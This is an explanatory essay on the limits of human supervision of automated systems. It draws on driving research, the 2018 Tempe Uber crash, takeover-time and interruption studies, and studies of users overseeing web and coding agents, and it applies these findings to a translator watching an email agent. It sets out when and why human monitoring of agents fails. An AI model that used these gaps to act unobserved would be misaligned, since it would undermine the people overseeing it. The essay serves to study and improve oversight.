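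All these versions share a safety weakness because the uncertainty is the driver's own. In the car-following example, a driver who is looking away can't see the car ahead start to brake, so the driver's uncertainty rises no faster when it does. The driver looks back at a time that suited the road as it was before the glance. Likewise, if the translator expects her agent to spend the next minute on receipts, she will wait as long as suits receipts before looking back, even if the agent has started writing to Anna.

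Senders and his colleagues called their model "a fair approximation of actual behavior" and left it to others to find out whether it was good enough for designing cars and roads.

### Choosing the moment

Drivers adjust their glances to what they can see. Tivesten and Dozza (2014), in *Driving context and visual-manual phone tasks influence glance behavior in naturalistic driving*, studied video from a fleet of 100 Volvos that people in Sweden used for everyday driving. They found 49 trips in which the driver dialled, texted or read on a phone, and compared each phone task with the half-minute before it. Drivers watched the road more and took fewer long glances away when they were turning, following another car or meeting an oncoming one, whether or not they were using the phone.

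However, the adjustment was weaker behind another car than in a turn or with oncoming traffic, probably because drivers can see a bend in advance and an oncoming car is obviously moving towards them, while a car ahead at a steady distance looks almost still. In the Swedish data, speed also affected how long drivers looked away while they used the phone, but not in normal driving.

In an earlier study for NHTSA, drivers following another car tended to look away when it was neither growing nor shrinking in their view, however near it was. Their glances away were also shorter on average than those of drivers in other studies who had no car in front of them. According to the study, this strategy is sensible as long as the car ahead doesn't brake suddenly.

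A driver can tell from a steady gap only that the car ahead has not braked yet. In the SHRP 2 recordings, drivers followed this cue well and seldom looked away while the gap was closing. Many of them crashed because the gap began to close just after they looked away. Often the car ahead hid a queue that had quickly built up in front of it, so the driver judged it safe to look away when the reason for the braking was already there.

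Much the same can happen with an agent. If it has just filed 20 receipts correctly, the translator has little reason to keep watching, and she may have no way of knowing that the next message in the inbox has a misleading banner. She would be following a sensible rule by looking away, and would still miss the deletion.

Even a well-timed glance can last too long. Tivesten and Dozza describe a model by Wierwille in which drivers readily take glances under one second and avoid those over 1.5 seconds. This habit keeps most glances short, but it doesn't adapt when the car ahead leaves the driver only 0.6 seconds.

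### What an average glance hides

In 2007 William Horrey and Christopher Wickens argued that researchers who compare average glance lengths may reach the wrong conclusion about safety. Crashes are rare and tend to come from unusual behaviour, such as a glance much longer than the driver's normal one. Horrey and Wickens used data from a driving simulator to show that comparing the longest glances can lead to a different conclusion about the same display than comparing the average ones. They also built a model of crash risk that used the whole spread of glance lengths together with features of the traffic.

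Two hypothetical drivers each look away from the road 100 times, for one second on average. Driver A takes 100 glances of exactly one second. Driver B takes 90 glances of 0.8 seconds and ten of 2.8 seconds. Both would meet NHTSA's limits on average glance length and on the share of long glances.

In the car-following example, with brakes that allow 8 m/s², both drivers can look away for about 1.1 seconds after the car ahead starts to brake and still avoid a crash. Driver A never looks away for that long, so no glance can cause a crash. Each of driver B's long glances includes about 1.7 seconds in which they would crash if the car ahead started to brake. The ten long glances include about 17 of these dangerous seconds in total, even though driver B's glances average one second.

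With braking at 6 m/s², both drivers can safely look away for only 0.6 seconds, and the difference between them disappears. Driver A now has 0.4 dangerous seconds in every glance, or 40 in total. Driver B has 18 from the short glances and 22 from the long ones, also 40. When every glance is too long, the risk depends on the total time spent looking away.

This may be why Horrey and Wickens could stress rare long glances while Victor's team found mostly short ones before crashes. If trouble develops slowly enough for drivers to survive a normal glance, the long glances cause the crashes. But a normal glance is enough to cause a crash when drivers follow closely and the car ahead brakes hard, and normal glances are much more common. Designers can't tell which kind of glance to worry about from glance records alone, because the answer also depends on how much time the situation leaves to react.

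Averages over time cause a similar problem. The SHRP 2 sample included 46 rear-end crashes from a database that already held millions of miles of driving, and over nearly all those miles the drivers' glances had no consequences. A driver can look away thousands of times behind a car that doesn't brake, and nothing happens whether the gap would have left half a second to react or five. Similarly, after a hundred uneventful lapses, the translator has good evidence that her agent rarely makes a serious mistake, but almost none about how quickly she would have had to catch one.

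## Why looking back is not the same as being ready to act

The driver in the car-following example needed about a second to brake after looking up from a phone. That driver had just been steering, with a foot near the pedals and a fair idea of the car's speed. Someone supervising an automated car may not have driven for twenty minutes. When the car makes a mistake, the supervisor has to look at the road, understand what is happening, decide whether to step in, and take control. Each step takes time, and a supervisor who looks at the road may still never take control.

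Engineers divide driving automation into levels by what the driver still has to do. At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and step in unprompted. At Level 3, the driver may do something else until the car issues a takeover request, a warning to take control. Watching an agent work is closer to Level 2, because an agent that has picked the wrong Anna usually gives no warning.

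### Tempe, 18 March 2018

One evening, an Uber test car was driving itself along a lit road in Tempe, Arizona. A paid operator sat behind the wheel to watch the system and the road, and to take over in an emergency. The car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the operator. The times below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

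| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 s | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | The car's sensors first detect Herzberg |
| 1.2 s | The software registers that a collision is imminent and that braking within its limits can't prevent it |
| About 1 s | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 s | The operator starts to steer left |

The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, and the operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. The software tracked Herzberg until the impact, but it classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. Uber had also designed it not to brake hard if braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it. In that situation the design relied on the operator, who was still looking down.

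She began to steer about a second after she looked up, which was not slow. The review that Markkula and colleagues cite gives 1.5 seconds as the time to brake for a real surprise. She was looking at the road again before the crash, but it made almost no difference.

Herzberg also started to cross at about the time the operator looked down, so there may have been little to see at that moment. NTSB investigators estimated that an alert operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and avoid her, according to the television station KVIA, which covered their public meeting. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes a re-enactment in which a police driver could see an officer at the same spot from at least 194 metres away. A car travelling at 45 mph takes nearly ten seconds to cover that distance, although an officer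 standing in the road is easier to notice than someone who has just stepped into it.

KVIA also reported that the operator had looked away for 34% of the trip, including 23 times in the last three minutes, or about once every eight seconds. That percentage is close to the 36% that Morando and colleagues found for ordinary drivers when the car controlled its own steering and speed. The two figures may count different things, since looking away can mean checking a mirror or looking at a phone. Still, a supervisor who tracked only the total might not have noticed anything unusual about the operator, even though her last glance away lasted about five seconds.

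### Why people watch reliable machines less

The NTSB called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", which means watching an automated system too little because it usually works. Researchers distinguish this from the vigilance decrement, in which people who keep watching for a rare event get worse at detecting it.

Norman Mackworth demonstrated the vigilance decrement in 1948, after the Royal Air Force asked how long radar operators could keep a useful watch. His volunteers watched a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small jumps once a second, and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and 26% in the second, and did only slightly worse over the following hour.

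Researchers disagree about why this happens. Some think watching is hard mental work that exhausts people, while others think it is so dull that people's minds wander. Caution may also explain part of the decline, because people who have learned that double jumps are rare want to be surer before they press the key. These explanations suggest different remedies, such as breaks for fatigue or something to do for boredom.

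In a classic 1993 experiment on complacency, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges for faults. The people were supposed to catch any faults the system missed. They caught about a third when the system's reliability stayed constant and about 80% when it alternated between high and low. People whose only task was to watch the gauges did it well, so the problem seems to come from doing other work alongside a system whose reliability is constant, which is the situation of most people who use agents.

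Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that missed faults don't prove complacency. Someone with several jobs should only rarely check a machine that rarely fails, and even the best schedule of checks will miss some faults. To show complacency, researchers would first have to work out how often the person should have checked. This seems right, so the translator isn't complacent merely because she ignores her agent while it files receipts.

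The Tempe operator is a clearer case. Her whole job was to watch, and failures were likely because the software was still in development. The NTSB ruled out fatigue and found that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip, so the vigilance decrement, in which attention fades after long watching, explains her behaviour poorly.

Uber made complacency easier. It had recently cut the crew from two operators to one, and it rarely reviewed its recordings of operators at work. It had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking while Uber's software drove. The NTSB listed the company's poor oversight of operators as a contributing cause. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

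### From the first look to the first action

Takeover time is how long a person needs to resume control from an automated system after being asked to. *Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) measured it in a BMW driving simulator. The car drove itself at 120 km/h on a motorway while the driver did a demanding visual task on a screen. Then the car ahead swerved away, revealing an accident that blocked the lane, and a tone and an icon told the driver to take over. Some drivers had five seconds before reaching the accident and others had seven. The team compared 28 of these distracted drivers with 13 people who drove manually throughout.

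The table shows the average time from the request to each step. The first two rows come from a 2014 paper by Gold and Bengler that used the same two warning times.

| Step | 5-second warning | 7-second warning |
|---|---|---|
| Looks at the road | 0.7 s | 0.9 s |
| Touches the steering wheel | 1.5 s | 1.8 s |
| Starts to brake | 2.1 s | 3.1 s |
| Starts to steer | 2.3 s | 3.7 s |

If the two papers are comparable, about two-thirds of the time before braking came after the driver had looked at the road. Drivers spent some of that time moving their hands. But drivers with the longer warning touched the wheel only 0.3 seconds later than those with the shorter one and braked one second later, so they probably spent most of the difference working out what to do.

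Drivers with the shorter warning responded faster but generally worse. Three of them couldn't cope in the time available, stopping needlessly or swerving onto the hard shoulder, for example. Few drivers in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, and some could have hit a car in the blind spot if there had been one. Even the seven-second group braked or swerved much harder than manual drivers, with peak accelerations averaging 5.7 m/s² against 1.8. The five-second group averaged 6.8, but with so few drivers, the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

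Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 such studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Several conditions made a large difference:

- Drivers holding a phone or other device took 1.33 seconds longer.
- Drivers took about a second less the second time they had to take over.
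- A request that drivers could only see took them 1.41 seconds longer to answer than one with a sound.
- Drivers with more time available took 1.35 seconds longer.

The last result explains much of the range. People in the experiment that produced the 19.79 seconds had a 60-second countdown and evidently saw no reason to hurry. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers to take over when nothing was wrong. Individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to The Irish Times' *Slow ‘takeover time’ a potential hazard in driverless cars, tests show*. Takeover time therefore measures how quickly people choose to act as well as how quickly they can.

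A person may need more than 2.72 seconds. Half the drivers in an experiment may take longer than its average, and the published averages leave out people who never responded. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where a crash hurts nobody. Zhang and colleagues say their results can't establish how much time is safe. They also point out that a fast response may be a sign of danger, since people respond fastest in emergencies.

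In most of these experiments, drivers also got a warning, which the translator won't get when her agent picks the wrong Anna. Drivers took about 0.6 seconds longer without a warning, even when the hazard was obvious, and a fault in the automation can be much harder to spot. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (2023) used a simulator to test drivers whose partly automated car malfunctioned. It concluded that people are generally unsuitable as monitors if they have to discover the fault by comparing what the car is doing with what it should be doing.

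### Looking at the warning instead of the road

A warning can also draw people's eyes to the wrong place. *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* (Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten, 2022) describes an experiment in which 30 Volvo employees rode in what they believed was a self-driving car on a public road in Gothenburg. A person in the back seat was actually driving, using a hidden steering wheel and pedals. The participants didn't have to supervise the car, and could read or use their phones until a tone and a message behind the steering wheel told them to take over. They then had six seconds to press two buttons.

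When the request came, 37% of the drivers were looking at the road. One second later only 8% were, because drivers had looked down to read the message. Most looked at it more than once before they settled. The group took 15 seconds to watch the road as much as in ordinary driving, and was no quicker by the fourth request.

So a driver can press the buttons, and become responsible for the car, before looking properly at the traffic. Similarly, a user could read and dismiss an alert about an agent before looking at what the agent has been doing. Nothing dangerous happened in the Gothenburg test, though, so we can't tell from it how many of the drivers would have missed a hazard.

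Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, studied the minute after a handover. They had 37 people use a simulated motorway car that gave back control every six minutes on one drive and, on another, whenever the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for ten seconds. On both drives, people made few steering corrections for about ten seconds and then a burst of them, and their steering took 35 to 40 seconds to settle. When the car had handed over because they were looking away, their eyes also took 15 to 20 seconds to return to the road and then kept wandering.

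That comparison isn't surprising, because a handover triggered by inattention reaches people when they are least ready for it. But the drivers were not helpless for 40 seconds. The team measured how steadily they steered, not whether they could avoid an obstacle, and Gold's drivers braked within two or three seconds. Stopping an agent is more like braking, since the person only has to recognise that something is wrong and press a button. Finishing the agent's half-written email is more like steering, and people who return to interrupted office work show a comparable delay, called the resumption lag.

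### Drivers who hit what they were looking at

The experiments so far mostly concern people who had looked away. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested whether keeping people looking was enough. On a test track, 106 Volvo employees supervised a car that followed another car at 70 km/h, steering and keeping its distance almost perfectly. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved, revealing a stationary inflatable car or a full garbage bag about three seconds ahead.

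In the first experiment, 30 drivers received brief instructions and no reminders to watch the road. Eleven of them looked away for more than eight seconds at least once, one for 39.6 seconds, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself in this experiment, and only six drivers steered to avoid the obstacle.

In the next two experiments, the car did not brake, and the team also tried to keep drivers engaged. In the second, 16 people read a manual that explained the car's limits, and received a warning if they looked away for more than 3.4 seconds. They stopped taking long glances away from the road. Halfway through the drive, the car drifted into the next lane. This might have taught them to be careful, but six did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, five drove into the garbage bag, although all five had kept their eyes on the road for the last five seconds.

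The third experiment added half an hour of training for 60 new drivers, with a video showing that the car would not detect obstacles in the road. Half of them also had to keep their hands on the wheel. Sixteen drivers still crashed, including nine from that half.

Across the two experiments, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle. Most of those who crashed in the third experiment said they had realised too late that they needed to act. On a scale from 1 to 7, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who didn't. One driver who crashed explained, "I thought that the car would brake or stop, thus I did not act." The team interpreted this to mean that these drivers were paying attention but had wrongly predicted what the car would do.

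A short delay of this kind can cause a crash. At 70 km/h, a driver who brakes at 8 m/s² one second after the obstacle appears will stop about 15 metres short of it. A driver who waits one more second, to see whether the car will brake, will hit it at about 8 metres per second. In the first experiment, the automatic braking began only two seconds before the car would have hit the obstacle, so someone who expected the car to brake would have had to wait until about then to find out that it wouldn't.

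Waiting is often the right choice, too. In *Do you trust me?*, Britten, Johns and colleagues (2023) gave people two hours in an apparently automated car, then had it brake or swerve for a cardboard box on a test track. The participants had been told beforehand that they didn't need to watch in this mode. Only two of the 34 whose behaviour could be analysed took over, and the rest were right not to, because the car avoided the box. To an observer, those who waited would have looked much like the drivers who hit the garbage bag, at least until the last second.

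The test-track rate of 28% shouldn't be applied to real roads, because the participants worked for the company that made the car, test leaders sat behind them, and a garbage bag does not look very dangerous. Some drivers said they had assumed that hitting it would be harmless. Some of the crashes also involved visual distraction. In the third experiment, 38% of the drivers who crashed had looked away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who didn't crash. The five drivers in the second experiment are better evidence that watching isn't enough, but five is a small sample.

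*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) compared ordinary driving with partial automation in a simulator, by day and after dark. In all three events where a hazard developed, drivers using automation took their first evasive action later and came closer to a collision. Automation clearly changed how soon drivers first looked at a possible hazard in only one event, in which a pedestrian never became a danger, and the researchers suspect that this result was due to chance. Drivers using automation seem to have noticed hazards at about the usual time but responded to them later.

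How someone looks at a scene may reveal more about their readiness to act than whether they are looking at it. Louw and colleagues (2016) used fog and secondary tasks to vary how detached 75 drivers were from an automated car. When the drivers had to attend to a developing hazard, the groups first looked in different places, but the differences vanished within a second, and no group crashed more than another. However, the drivers who crashed in the first emergency had moved their eyes erratically.

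### What this means for defining a lapse

A lapse in oversight can continue after the person looks back. The distracted drivers in Gold's study then needed more than another second to brake, and the drivers in Gothenburg needed about 15 seconds to watch the road normally again. A product that stops timing a lapse at the first glance back will underestimate how long the agent has gone without effective oversight.

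When readiness is judged by where people look, they can also learn to pass the test just by looking in the right place. In the Leeds simulator, about half the drivers had learned by the third handover that they could keep the automation running by keeping their head and eyes forward. Some of them may have supervised better as a result, but others may have faced forward without supervising any better.

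A definition based on attention avoids that problem in principle, but it doesn't cover the drivers who watched the garbage bag approach and trusted the car to avoid it, because they were paying attention. Their mistake is better treated as a separate kind of failure, a wrong expectation about what the machine will do. Shortening lapses in attention won't prevent it, and the reminders and training that Victor and colleagues tried did not eliminate it.

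The translator could make the same mistake without looking at her phone. She watches the agent fill in the wrong Anna's address and notices that it looks unfamiliar. The agent has corrected its own slips twice that morning, so she waits for it to correct this one, and it presses Send. A camera on her laptop would show her watching the screen throughout.

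## How people divide their time between watching and other work

The translator gave her inbox to an agent so that she could work on a translation. She will translate for a while, check on the agent, and go back to translating. Psychologists call this task interleaving, which means switching back and forth between two tasks, each of which either pauses or continues while the person attends to the other. Her translation stops when she looks away from it, but the agent keeps working, so at each check she has to catch up on what the agent has done and then find her place in the translation again.

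### From the document to the agent and back

Janssen, Iqbal and colleagues (2019), in *Interrupted by my car?*, divide the switch from other work to an automated car, and back again, into ten stages. For the translator, they would look like this:

1. An alert or a thought of her own prompts her to check the agent.
2. She looks up from the document for the first time.
3. She works out what the agent is doing.
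4. She puts the document aside.
5. She takes control, for example by pausing the agent.
6. She corrects the address.
7. She lets the agent carry on.
8. She stops watching it.
9. She finds her place in the document.
10. She starts translating again.

The order can vary. She may look back and forth several times before she puts the document aside, and she may reread her last sentence while still watching the agent. If nothing is wrong, she skips the middle stages.

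People in offices start about half of all interruptions themselves, according to a study that Janssen and colleagues cite. The translator's agent won't alert her to a wrong address, so she will catch one only if she interrupts herself in time.

An overseer's own work largely determines when she checks on the agent. People tend to switch at natural breakpoints, between one part of a task and the next. Halfway through a sentence, a translator has its structure and a half-chosen verb in her head. At the full stop she can forget both, and she can start the next sentence when she comes back. Experiments have linked switching at breakpoints to lower stress and mental workload. But the agent's actions don't necessarily coincide with breakpoints in her document, and it may well fill in an address while she is in the middle of a paragraph.

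People sometimes stay with a task even when another is more urgent. In *Text a Bit Longer or Drive Now?*, Ch, Fortier and colleagues (2024) ran two simulator experiments, each with 24 people who texted while the car drove itself. When the car alerted them to take over, they had 10 or 30 seconds to do so. In the second experiment, they were playing twenty questions by text. Players who had asked three or more questions were more likely to finish the round before driving than those who had asked one or two.

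In the first experiment, most drivers kept using the phone until they were ready to switch to driving in one go. On average, they looked at the road 7.3 seconds after the request and took control at 8.0 seconds, which left them less than a second to see what was ahead. A minority looked up after 1.4 seconds, went back to the phone, and took over at 11.9 seconds. The two groups drove about equally well afterwards, but the road was straight and almost empty, so there was little for a hurried driver to overlook. The translator would probably do better to copy the minority, because she could see from a quick look at the agent whether she has time to finish her sentence.

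People who switch between watching and another task might also become more absorbed in the other task and look away for longer each time. *Does order matter?* (Lee, Roberts and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 80 people who drove on highways near Boston while tuning a radio or entering an address by voice. Tuning took about 13 glances at the controls, averaging 1.02 seconds each, and entering the address took about 23, averaging 0.91 seconds. The glances did not get consistently longer, and over the first 14 glances at the radio, each was about a hundredth of a second shorter than the last.

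The first glance tended to be shorter than later ones. In the radio task, this was true of the 40 drivers who began by pressing a large power button, but not of the 40 who began with a small button in a row of similar ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that the design of the controls matters more than how far into the task the driver is. Both tasks were short, and the drivers had an obvious reason to keep looking up. Someone absorbed in reading a contract has less reason to look up at an agent that has worked well all morning.

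### How a suspended goal fades

When the translator looks up, she suspends a goal, such as finishing the clause about late payment. In 2002, Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton proposed a model of what happens to such goals in memory. Each goal has a level of activation, and the person acts on whichever is most active at that moment. A goal becomes more active when the person thinks about it and fades when they stop, quickly at first and then more slowly, while older goals compete with it. The further it has faded, the longer the person takes to resume it. Rehearsing the goal during the interruption slows the fading, and a cue on the screen, such as a cursor at the end of the last word, helps the person recall it.

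*The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) measured how the resumption lag, the time between returning to a task and taking the first useful action in it, grows with the length of the interruption. Students programmed a simulated video recorder, and every few seconds the screen switched to a task where they had to follow a moving aeroplane with the mouse. They clicked about every 0.95 seconds without interruptions, but took 1.55 seconds to make their first click after one.

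A second experiment used interruptions of 3 to 58 seconds. The average lags fitted this curve closely:

resumption lag in milliseconds = 1032 + 189 × ln(interruption in seconds)

The curve gives a lag of 1.24 seconds after a 3-second interruption, 1.52 seconds after 13 seconds and 1.80 seconds after 58 seconds. Lengthening an interruption from 3 to 13 seconds adds about as much delay as lengthening it from 13 to 58. Monk and colleagues suggest that people who alternate between tasks should switch at least every 15 seconds if they want to resume quickly.

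The lag also depended on what people did during the interruption. In a third experiment, it averaged 1.32 seconds after a blank screen, 1.61 seconds after the aeroplane, and 1.79 seconds after a task in which students listened to letters and compared each one with the one before. The lag also grew fastest with the letter task, presumably because it left students no chance to rehearse. If the same holds for overseeing agents, the translator will take longer to return to her agent after working on a difficult clause than after drinking a cup of tea.

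The lags are too small to matter much, and they come from students pressing buttons on a simple device that showed some of its state. Someone returning to a long sentence in a contract surely needs more than two seconds. The shape of the curve is more useful because it suggests that memory for the next step fades most in the first 15 seconds of an interruption. The experiments did not test interruptions longer than a minute.

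### Losing one's place in three seconds

People who resume quickly may resume in the wrong place. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) had 300 students repeat a cycle of seven small tasks, one for each letter of UNRAVEL, in order. For example, U meant deciding whether a character was underlined or in italics, and R whether it was red or yellow. About every six steps, the students had to type a few characters, then resume where they had left off.

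| Interruption | Average length | Wrong step straight afterwards | Wrong step at other times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing four characters | 4.4 s | 5.8% | 1.8% |
| Typing two letters | 2.8 s | 4.3% | 2.0% |

The interruptions caused no extra mistakes within a step, such as calling a red character yellow. After the shorter interruption, which lasted only as long as an ordinary step, the students were no slower than usual, so those who chose the wrong step probably didn't know they had lost their place. The researchers conclude that fading alone can't explain the errors, and that even a brief shift of attention can break the link between one step and the next.

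The effect was strong partly because nothing on the screen showed which step came next. In earlier studies with more informative displays, people mostly slowed down after an interruption and made no more errors than before. Even in this experiment, about 19 out of 20 resumptions were correct. An agent that lists its completed actions gives the overseer some of the help the students lacked.

The result matters most to someone checking items in order. Suppose the agent has drafted ten emails and the translator is going through the addresses when her phone buzzes. She switches off the sound, looks back, and starts one line too far down, so she never checks the line with the wrong Anna's address. After the longer interruptions, students more often repeated a step than skipped one, and repeating a check would take her only a moment. Skipping a line is more dangerous, but ticking each address as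 she checks it would prevent most skips.

A pause before resuming may also help. Janssen and colleagues describe an experiment by Duncan Brumby and others in which people made fewer errors when they had to wait briefly before resuming, perhaps because they used the time to work out where they were in the task. Other researchers found that people who had to wait sometimes switched to a third task instead.

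### When the other task doesn't wait

In most of these experiments, the interrupted task did not change until the person came back. This matches the translator's document fairly well but not her agent, which keeps working while she is away. When she returns to the agent, her memory of it has faded and is also out of date.

If an agent acts every five seconds, an overseer who looks away will find three new actions after 15 seconds, 12 after a minute and 120 after ten minutes. Her memory of the last step she saw may be about as poor after one minute as after ten, but the number of actions she has missed keeps growing. She can skip most of them if she only wants to know what the agent is doing now, but she has to go back through the list to find out whether it has already deleted something important.

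Her mind may also still be on the translation. In a study by David Strayer and colleagues, drivers who had finished a task on a device in the car still responded more slowly to another task up to 27 seconds later. Janssen and colleagues point out that the device tasks needed little memory or planning, which makes the lingering effect more surprising, and they call for other researchers to repeat the finding.

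Short interruptions make it easier for people to resume their own work, but someone who has to take control needs time to understand the situation first. Janssen and colleagues suggest that designers keep the interruption short when the driver only has to answer a simple question, such as whether to take the fast or the scenic route. When the driver has to steer, they recommend a warning well in advance, perhaps 20 to 40 seconds, so that the driver can reach a breakpoint and look at the road a few times before taking over. An AI agent could give similar notice before a step it can identify as important, but not before a mistake it hasn't detected.

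### How often is it worth looking?

In 1970, Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, treated the choice of when to look as an economic problem. In his model, a supervisor looks at a process, adjusts its controls, and then decides how long to wait before looking again. Each look carries a penalty, but the longer the supervisor waits, the less they know about the current state of the process. Sheridan's method estimates in advance how much a new look would improve the supervisor's decisions, and chooses the interval that gives the best result after subtracting the penalty for looking.

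A much simpler calculation shows how this works. Suppose each look takes five seconds from the translator's own work, including the time to find her place again. Her agent makes one mistake every 30 minutes on average, and each minute that a mistake goes unnoticed adds a minute of repairs. If she looks at regular intervals, a mistake will have gone unnoticed for half an interval on average when she finds it.

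| Time between looks | Looking, per hour | Repairs, per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 10 min | 0.5 min | 10.5 min |
| 1 min | 5 min | 1 min | 6 min |
| 2 min 14 s | 2.2 min | 2.2 min | 4.5 min |
| 5 min | 1 min | 5 min | 6 min |
| 10 min | 0.5 min | 10 min | 10.5 min |

The best interval is the one at which looking and repairs cost the same:

best interval = √(2 × cost of a look ÷ (mistakes per minute × cost per unnoticed minute))

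The best checking frequency grows with the square root of the agent's mistake rate, so she should look twice as often if the agent makes four times as many mistakes. She doesn't need to be precise, though, since with any interval between one and five minutes she loses at most about a minute and a half more per hour than with the best interval.

All this assumes that damage builds up steadily. That may be true when the agent is filing receipts in the wrong folder, but the email to the wrong Anna does all its damage at once, four seconds after the address appears. If the translator glances over every 2 minutes and 14 seconds, she has about a 3% chance of looking during those four seconds. To be sure of catching the email, she would have to look at least every four seconds, and since each look takes five seconds, she would have no time left to translate.

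People don't follow the best schedule even when the penalties are clear. *Supervisory sampling and control* describes an experiment in which people chose when to sample a randomly varying signal and tried to predict its value. They were penalised for both sampling and errors, and their behaviour fell short of the best strategy in several consistent ways. The translator has a harder problem because she doesn't know how often her agent makes mistakes or how much harm the next one will do.

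### How many agents can one person run?

Robotics researchers have used a similar trade-off to estimate how many machines one person can supervise. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring the performance back up. While one robot works alone, the person can attend to others in turn, so the maximum is about:

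number of robots = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich of Brigham Young University developed these measures in the early 2000s and called the number of robots one person can manage "fan-out". Suppose the translator's agents can each work for six minutes without attention, and she needs 90 seconds to check and correct one. The formula gives 6 ÷ 1.5 + 1 = 5 agents. Checking all five takes her seven and a half minutes, by which time the first needs attention again, so she has no time left to translate. If she wants to keep half her time for her own work, she can run only two.

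Even this figure is optimistic, because it assumes that switching between agents takes no time. If she needs another 30 seconds on each visit to remember what that agent was doing, the interaction time rises to two minutes and the maximum falls to four. The formula also assumes that the agents are alike, work independently and never need her at the same moment. In practice, two agents will sometimes need her at the same time, and one will have to wait.

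In 2008 Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added such waiting times to the estimate of how many simulated drones one person could supervise. The estimate fell by up to 67%, mostly because operators lost track of the situation and were slow to notice that a drone needed attention. A 67% cut would leave the translator with one agent instead of five.

The choice of "acceptable level" matters even more. Neglect time best suits a robot that gradually drifts off course, but an agent can file receipts perfectly for an hour and then send a quote to the wrong client within four seconds. If the translator must be able to prevent that mistake, the neglect time is four seconds, and the formula gives barely more than one agent, however well the agent performs on average.

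### What people do with web agents

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people who each did 20 tasks with an agent in a web browser. The researchers set half of the tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for no more than $2,000, and the participants chose the rest. Participants could pause the agent, take some steps themselves, and hand control back.

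In a typical assigned task, the agent took about seven steps in 93 seconds and the person took one or two in 24 seconds. People did less in the tasks they had chosen, averaging 0.9 steps. They stepped in when the agent clicked the wrong thing, got stuck in a loop, or struggled with a menu or a captcha. Some stopped it in advance because they feared a mistake they couldn't undo. Others discovered what they wanted only by watching. One user asked for toothpaste without naming a brand and had to specify one once the agent's choices began to appear.

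The researchers used a clustering algorithm to sort the participants into four groups:

- Hands-off users rarely stepped in and let the agent do most tasks from start to finish.
- Takeover users seldom stepped in, usually did so late, and then tended to finish the task themselves.
- Hands-on users stepped in often, also fairly late, and alternated with the agent.
- Collaborative users stepped in earlier and more selectively, and consistently gave control back.

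Because there were only 20 people and the number of groups was fixed, these types are best read as a description of the sample. They also describe what people did, which doesn't show what they were paying attention to. The records would look the same whether a hands-off user watched every step and found nothing to correct or read messages throughout.

That gap also affects attempts to predict when people will want to intervene. Guo and colleagues trained AI models on the recordings to make this prediction. People intervened at about one step in seven, so a model that always predicted no intervention was right 85% of the time. The best trained model was no more accurate overall, and it scored 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed interventions and false alarms.

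Sixteen people then tried an agent that asked for help when a model predicted that they would step in, and their ratings were 36.8% higher on average than those for the original agent. The ratings covered things like effort and sense of control, so they don't show that the agent's mistakes were easier to catch. When a user misses a mistake, the recording contains no intervention, so a model trained on it learns to treat that moment as one where nobody needed to step in.

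### What changes with experience

Anthropic studied many more people using its coding agent, Claude Code, in a February 2026 report that appears in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users let the agent act without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, according to Blockchain News, while those with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

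Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users interrupt more often when something seems unusual. A plausible explanation is that they have stopped checking every action and learned what to look for. But part of the increase may have a simpler cause, which is that people who let the agent run can stop it only by interrupting, while people who approve every action can refuse a bad one. People who reach 750 sessions are also unlikely to be typical of everyone who tries the tool.

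These users have moved from approving actions towards watching them live, so a lapse in attention can do more harm than it could when they started. The interruption rate doesn't measure how well they watch, because it leaves out the mistakes they missed.

The approval figures are also an uncertain measure of trust. When Anthropic collected them, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. As the report points out, some people may have adjusted the product to suit their preferences as they got to know it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users on several plans now start in a mode that replaces this manual review, so they no longer have to decide to stop approving each action.

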